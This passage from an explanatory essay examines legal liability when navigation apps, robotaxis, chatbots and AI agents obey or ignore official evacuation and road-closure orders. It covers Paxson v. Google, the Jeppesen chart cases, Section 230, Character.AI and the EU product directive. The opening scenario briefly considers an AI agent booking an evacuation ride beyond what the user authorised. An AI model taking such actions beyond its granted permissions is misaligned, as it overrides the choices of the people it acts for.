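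If the parcel held her father's inhaler, the agent would learn from her insistence something that the sheriff may not know. Someone might then have to go in, but a courier on a scooter would be a poor choice. The agent could give her the emergency number, draft a short message with her father's address and condition, and keep the courier at the boundary in case a fire crew can take the parcel from there.

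The agent shouldn't book the father's ride without permission. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a request to deliver a phone doesn't authorise an agent to arrange somebody's evacuation. He may already have left with a neighbour, and the car might have carried someone else. His daughter could give permission beforehand, for example by telling the agent to offer him a ride costing up to $100 if officials order his street to evacuate.

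OpenAI suggests recording such permissions with a list of allowed tools, a maximum cost and an end time, after which the agent must stop until someone renews the permissions. An end time of 3 p.m. would be a bad choice here because the agent could stop halfway through arranging the ride. The agent should also send her father the driver's details as soon as it has them, in case the fire disables the phone network.

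## Who is liable when a system obeys an order or ignores it

If the Alder County courier rides into the fire, or the father dies because a robotaxi turned back, a court may have to decide who pays. The answer depends largely on whether the system obeyed the order and whether the order was right.

| | The order was right | The order was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system obeyed | Usually no harm, though a car may leave someone behind | The order sends someone into danger, who could sue the company, the agency or the maker of the alert software |
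| The system ignored it | Someone enters the danger area and could sue the company | Usually no harm, though the company may have broken a rule |

Courts don't appear to have decided a case exactly like any of these. The closest cases concern maps, aviation charts, a book about mushrooms and a chatbot.

### Ignoring an order that was right

In the United States, an injured person would probably sue the company for negligence. They would have to show that the company owed them reasonable care and that its failure to take that care caused the injury. A company isn't careless for missing a danger it had no way of knowing about, so these cases often depend on notice, meaning what the company knew or should have known. A signed evacuation order is excellent evidence of notice, especially if the company's log shows when it arrived, to the minute.

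Robotaxi companies are probably more exposed to liability than app makers. California requires anyone who carries passengers for payment to use the utmost care for their safety. Its courts can also presume negligence when a company breaks a safety law, and the two-minute duty in section 38751 could count as one. A map company can argue that the driver chose the road.

Either company could argue that obeying the order would have made no difference. If a family in west Altadena drove into the fire at 3 a.m., their app didn't harm them by ignoring an alert sent at 3:25.

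The driver's own carelessness can also reduce or eliminate the damages. Suppose a jury values a driver's injuries at $1 million and finds the driver 30 percent at fault for passing a roadblock. In California the driver would receive $700,000. In North Carolina, one of the few states where a claimant's own negligence normally defeats the whole claim, the driver would receive nothing.

### Paxson v. Google

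The best-known American lawsuit over a navigation app comes from North Carolina. On 30 September 2022 Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, following Google Maps in the dark and rain through a neighbourhood he didn't know. According to the lawsuit, the app sent him onto a bridge that had collapsed in 2013 and never been repaired. His car fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, and he drowned. Schoenbaum (2023) reported in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* that state troopers said there were no barriers or warning signs.

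His widow, Alicia Paxson, sued Google in Wake County Superior Court on 19 September 2023. The suit also names two companies and a man, James Tarlton, as responsible for the road and bridge, according to her lawyers' announcement, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023). The state patrol had said that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge.

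The case against Google rests mainly on the claim that the company knew or should have known about the error. In September 2020 a Hickory resident used the "suggest an edit" feature in Google Maps to report that it was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. Google confirmed by email that November that it had received her report and was reviewing it. The family says Google did nothing more, and that it could have noticed from its own traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. WCNC, a Charlotte television station, showed that MapQuest's app displayed a gap in the road where Google's did not, which suggests the error was avoidable. The family's lawyers say Google Maps still showed the bridge as passable after the company learned of the death.

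Google expressed sympathy and told the Associated Press that its goal was "to provide accurate routing information", Schoenbaum reported. Google could argue that Paxson was careless himself, a defence that McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father’s Death* (2023) discusses. The family also accuses Google of gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which would support punitive damages and help them overcome that defence, because in North Carolina a driver's ordinary carelessness doesn't defeat a claim of gross negligence.

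Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) argued that Google should have responded better to the reports, but doubted that it was negligent. The owners could still be liable if Google isn't, since they could have put up a barrier.

No ruling, settlement or trial in the case appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it has not set a precedent. The case also offers little direct guidance on ignoring an official order, because no authority had closed the bridge. Google had messages from a resident, which it would have had to check, whereas a company that receives a signed closure order knows who sent it. If a jury decided that the resident's messages gave Google enough notice, an official closure order would surely be enough. A win for Google would be less informative, since it might have won because the reports came from a stranger.

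### Whether a route is a product or published speech

If a route counts as a product, a victim may be able to sue under strict product liability, which makes a company pay for injuries that its defective product causes even if it took reasonable care. Most states allow such claims, but North Carolina doesn't. In *Can Google Maps be held liable for negligence?*, Wasser (2023) used the Paxson case to ask whether GPS navigation is a product or a service.

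The closest precedents concern Jeppesen, which sells charts to pilots. In 1964, an airliner crashed near Las Vegas while its crew was using a Jeppesen approach chart. The chart's numbers were correct, but its top and side views used different scales, which could mislead a pilot about how far out it was safe to fly low. In 1981, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated the chart as a defective product. Two years later, another appeals court also treated a chart as a defective product because it wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at an airport in West Virginia.

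Books get much more protection. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild ones to eat, and both needed liver transplants. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The judges compared an aviation chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to work as designed might count as a product.

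A navigation app's instruction to turn left in 200 metres is closer to the compass, because the app calculates it for one driver, who can't easily check it at night. A chatbot's paragraph about an evacuation is more like the book, although the chatbot writes it for a single reader. An AI agent that sends a courier into a fire isn't publishing anything.

But in an early case over Google Maps, a Utah judge ruled in 2011 that Google owed no duty of care to a woman hit by a car while following its walking directions. The judge treated Google much like a publisher. Courthouse News' *Google Maps Suit Takes Wrong Legal Direction* called the case possibly the first "defective content" lawsuit against an online publisher. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and people rely on live directions far more now than they did then.

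The general rules may also be changing in ways that help victims. Sanchez (2026) argues that the latest *Restatement* of product liability law, a summary that American judges often follow, widened the definition of a product to include some intangible things but still excludes services. Navigation companies will therefore probably call their apps services.

### Section 230 and AI output

Companies may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Bergman (2023), a lawyer who represents parents suing social media companies, describes how broadly courts have read it. The law would probably protect a company whose feed failed to remove a user's false all-clear, and perhaps one whose app displayed a sheriff's mistaken order word for word. It should give the company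 less protection for a route that the app calculates from that order, because the company's own software produced the route.

Courts have increasingly allowed claims about a company's own design. Snapchat used to have a filter that showed a user's speed over a photo or video, and parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash argued that it encouraged dangerous driving. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 didn't block their claim, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Manins reported in *Snapchat settles lawsuit over the app's discontinued speed filter* (2026) that Snap had settled a separate suit over a 2015 crash in Georgia without admitting liability, shortly before a trial due to start on 2 November 2026.

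Recommendations may also fall outside Section 230. In 2024 another federal appeals court refused TikTok immunity for content that its algorithm had recommended, so a company whose feed pushes a false all-clear to thousands of people could face a greater risk of liability than one that only stores it. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their platforms defectively and failed to warn of the dangers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*. That case concerned addiction, but an app maker could face the same argument about a routing program that ignores evacuation zones.

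The most important ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let Garcia's product liability claim over the app's design proceed and rejected the argument that software can never be a product, as Chambers explains. But the judge allowed the claim only where it concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

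The distinction is hard to apply to an emergency. In July 2025, Grok told someone that a tsunami warning was over. Suppose a chatbot gave a false answer like that and the person drowned. The answer looks like expression, but a lawyer could describe the defect as a failure to check the official warning before answering, which fits the Florida ruling much better.

Garcia's case won't answer the question because Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle it and several similar suits, with no admission of liability in the filings, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. More cases are coming, including a product liability suit over Google's Gemini that reached federal court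 in California in November 2026, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

In another ruling from May 2025, a Georgia judge rejected the radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters stood accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the story. A frightened person on a beach is much less likely than a journalist to check what a chatbot says.

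### Obeying an order that was wrong

A company that obeyed a mistaken order will argue that following officials was reasonable. In a negligence case it will often be right, because courts judge a company by what it knew at the time. The argument is weaker if the car's cameras showed flames ahead, or if the order told a whole county to evacuate.

Strict liability could be much harsher, as another Jeppesen case shows. In 1973 a cargo plane hit a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska. Jeppesen had based its chart on the federal government's published approach procedure, and it argued that it shouldn't pay for the government's mistake. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict against Jeppesen in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985). The company had turned the government's text into its own chart, and it could have checked the procedure and asked for a correction. A navigation company likewise turns a sheriff's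 polygon into a route, so it might have to pay even if it copied the polygon correctly.

Jeppesen could have declined to sell the chart, though, while a robotaxi company in California can't refuse a geofencing message. A company has a better defence when the law required exactly what it did. But section 38751 doesn't specify a route, so if a closure like the one in Lahaina turned a robotaxi back towards a fire, the passengers could still argue that the company chose a dangerous one.

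The victim might also sue the maker of the alert software. If the software dropped the boundary from an alert without notifying the county, its maker could be more at fault than either the county or the robotaxi company.

Obeying a correct order can still cause harm if it means a car leaves someone behind. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so a company that never accepted a resident's booking probably owes nothing. Its position is weaker if it told the resident to wait and then cancelled, because the resident may have turned down a lift from a neighbour in the meantime. The company therefore has a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to tell people immediately that no car is coming.

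### Immunity for officials and mobile carriers

Officials who issue a bad order rarely have to pay damages. California protects public employees from liability for decisions that the law leaves to their judgement, even if they judge badly, and its Emergency Services Act gives state and local government similar protection. These protections exist because a sheriff who feared a lawsuit after every unnecessary evacuation might wait too long to order the next one.

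Federal law works similarly. In November 1980, fishermen drowned off Massachusetts in a storm that the National Weather Service had failed to forecast while one of its data buoys was out of order. A judge awarded three families $1.25 million. An appeals court reversed the award in 1986 because decisions about how to run a forecasting system, including its buoys, were matters of government policy.

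Immunity can depend on whether an official was exercising judgement, as a sheriff does when choosing which hills to evacuate. A dispatcher who reads out the wrong street number may not be protected. Carolina Journal's *Judge rejects Raleigh’s motion to dismiss suit over 2022 parade death* reports that a judge refused to let the city of Raleigh rely on governmental immunity after an 11-year-old girl died at its Christmas parade. A city has months to plan a parade, so the ruling is a poor guide to an evacuation that a commander orders in ten minutes.

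Governments sometimes pay anyway. Hawaii and Maui County joined a settlement of about $4 billion over the 2023 Maui fires, in which no one admitted liability. The settlement covered the disaster as a whole, so it doesn't show that the county would have lost a case about the roadblocks.

Congress has gone further for mobile carriers. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission duties*, a carrier that transmits emergency alerts and meets its obligations isn't liable to its subscribers or users for harm from sending an alert or failing to send one. The protection also covers its employees and vendors. A carrier that chooses not to carry alerts can't be held liable for that choice alone. A U.S. House of Representatives (2026) bill would give the same protection to companies that transmit alerts by satellite.

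The carriers' protection doesn't extend to a company that reads an alert and turns a car round.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will give European victims a clearer route to compensation for harm from products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product, even if users get it free. An older app is covered once its maker substantially modifies it after that date, which can happen through an update.

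The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) also distinguishes products from speech differently. Under its explanatory notes, information as such is not a product, so an e-book about mushrooms is not covered. But the continuous supply of traffic data in a navigation system counts as part of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control. A navigation system could therefore be defective if its data omitted a road closure.

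A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An on-screen warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe. A product that becomes dangerous when it loses its internet connection can also be defective, which matters for any robotaxi that receives orders over a mobile network.

Companies have a defence if they prove that the defect was due to compliance with legal requirements. Under the explanatory notes, this defence is narrow because compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. If a law required driverless cars to stay off officially closed roads, and a mistaken closure left a car with no safe route, the company could probably use the defence. The company couldn't use it if the car had a safe route but stopped beside a flooding ravine, because the law didn't require the car to stop there. The defence also wouldn't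 help a company that chose to follow an alert it was free to ignore. It is unclear whether one mayor's order counts as a legal requirement or whether the defence covers only general rules about products.

Forged orders are even riskier for the company. If attackers exploit a security weakness that made the product defective, the company can't reduce its liability by blaming them. Victims can also ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as its record of the orders it received. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

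The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so a passenger who misses a flight because of a false closure cannot claim compensation under it. It also applies only to companies, so national law decides whether a victim can sue the officials who issued the order.

### What these rules reward

A company that knows about an order and ignores it takes the largest legal risk. But an American app maker may find it cheaper not to receive orders at all than to obey them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a county issues 100 orders, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Each right order the company doesn't follow, and each wrong one it obeys, does $1 million of harm. Connecting to the alert system costs $1 million. Victims recover their losses 60 percent of the time if the company ignored an order it had, 40 percent of the time if it obeyed a wrong one, and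 5 percent of the time if it never received the order. The company would then expect to pay $55 million if it connected and ignored every order, $5 million if it connected and obeyed every order, and $4.5 million if it never connected.

| The company's choice | Harm to the public | Cost to the company now | Cost with a full safe harbour for obeying | Cost with a duty to receive orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
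| Obeys every order | $10 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| Receives orders and ignores them | $90 million | $55 million | $55 million | $55 million |
| Never connects | $90 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $27 million |

At present this company saves half a million dollars by staying disconnected, although that does nine times as much harm as obeying. In the last column, a duty to receive orders is assumed to raise the victims' chance of winning a lawsuit from 5 to 30 percent. Both reforms make obeying the cheapest choice, but a safe harbour takes $4 million from the victims of wrong orders. The percentages are guesses, and different ones could remove the company's incentive to stay disconnected or strengthen it.

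*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court decision about tugboats, supports a duty to receive orders. In March 1928, two tugs caught in a gale off New Jersey lost the coal barges they were towing. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the storm warnings that had led other crews to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. FEMA's alert feed is free, so the same argument is easier to make against a navigation company that never signed up.

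California law requires robotaxi companies to answer an emergency line, so they can't stay disconnected. The rules mostly reward them for obeying on time. American law also gives app makers a reason to display an order without acting on it, since they may be able to claim Section 230 immunity for the sheriff's words but probably not for routes they generate. Europe's directive makes that strategy less attractive.

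### A safe harbour and the people it leaves out

Legislators could give companies a safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits when they obey a genuine order in good faith. The case for this protection is strongest where the law requires a company to obey within two minutes. It seems unfair to make a company pay damages for obeying an order that it would have been punished for ignoring.

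But officials are usually immune already. Suppose a mistaken road closure sends a robotaxi into a fire and a passenger's injuries cost $2 million. If the company is protected too, the passenger may have nobody to sue except perhaps the maker of the alert software, which may have done nothing wrong. A mobile carrier's customers may also have nobody to sue over a mistaken alert, but they at least decided for themselves how to respond to it.

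A complete safe harbour would also remove the company's financial reason to notice obvious mistakes. A better version would protect the company only if it met the usual conditions for automatic obedience, such as verifying the sender and keeping a log. The company would lose that protection if its car drove towards visible flames. The test should be what a reasonably equipped car would have detected, because a test based only on what the company actually knew would reward it for fitting fewer cameras.

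Even with those conditions, some victims would have no claim, so the safe harbour should come with a compensation fund. The United States has had one for most routine vaccines since the late 1980s. Injured people claim from the fund first, rather than suing the manufacturer, and the fund is financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. A levy of 10 cents on 20 million robotaxi rides would raise $2 million a year, enough for the injured passenger in the example. But the fund has to pay claims in practice, and a separate American programme for pandemic vaccines has rejected most of those it has decided.

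Whether the county should contribute is less clear. Making it pay part of each award would encourage more careful orders but could also make the sheriff hesitate to issue them, which immunity is meant to prevent. Publishing each county's record of wrong orders might encourage accuracy with less risk of delay.

In the European Union, a national safe harbour couldn't block claims under the new directive, because member states may not limit a company's liability to victims. Member states may still set up compensation schemes for people who can't recover damages because no company is liable, including when a company successfully uses the defence of legal compliance.

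A levy on robotaxi fares wouldn't help someone injured while following a free map app. App makers also face less pressure than robotaxi companies, because they have no two-minute deadline and can warn a driver without choosing the route. Legislators could require app makers to connect to official closure data, while leaving victims free to sue.
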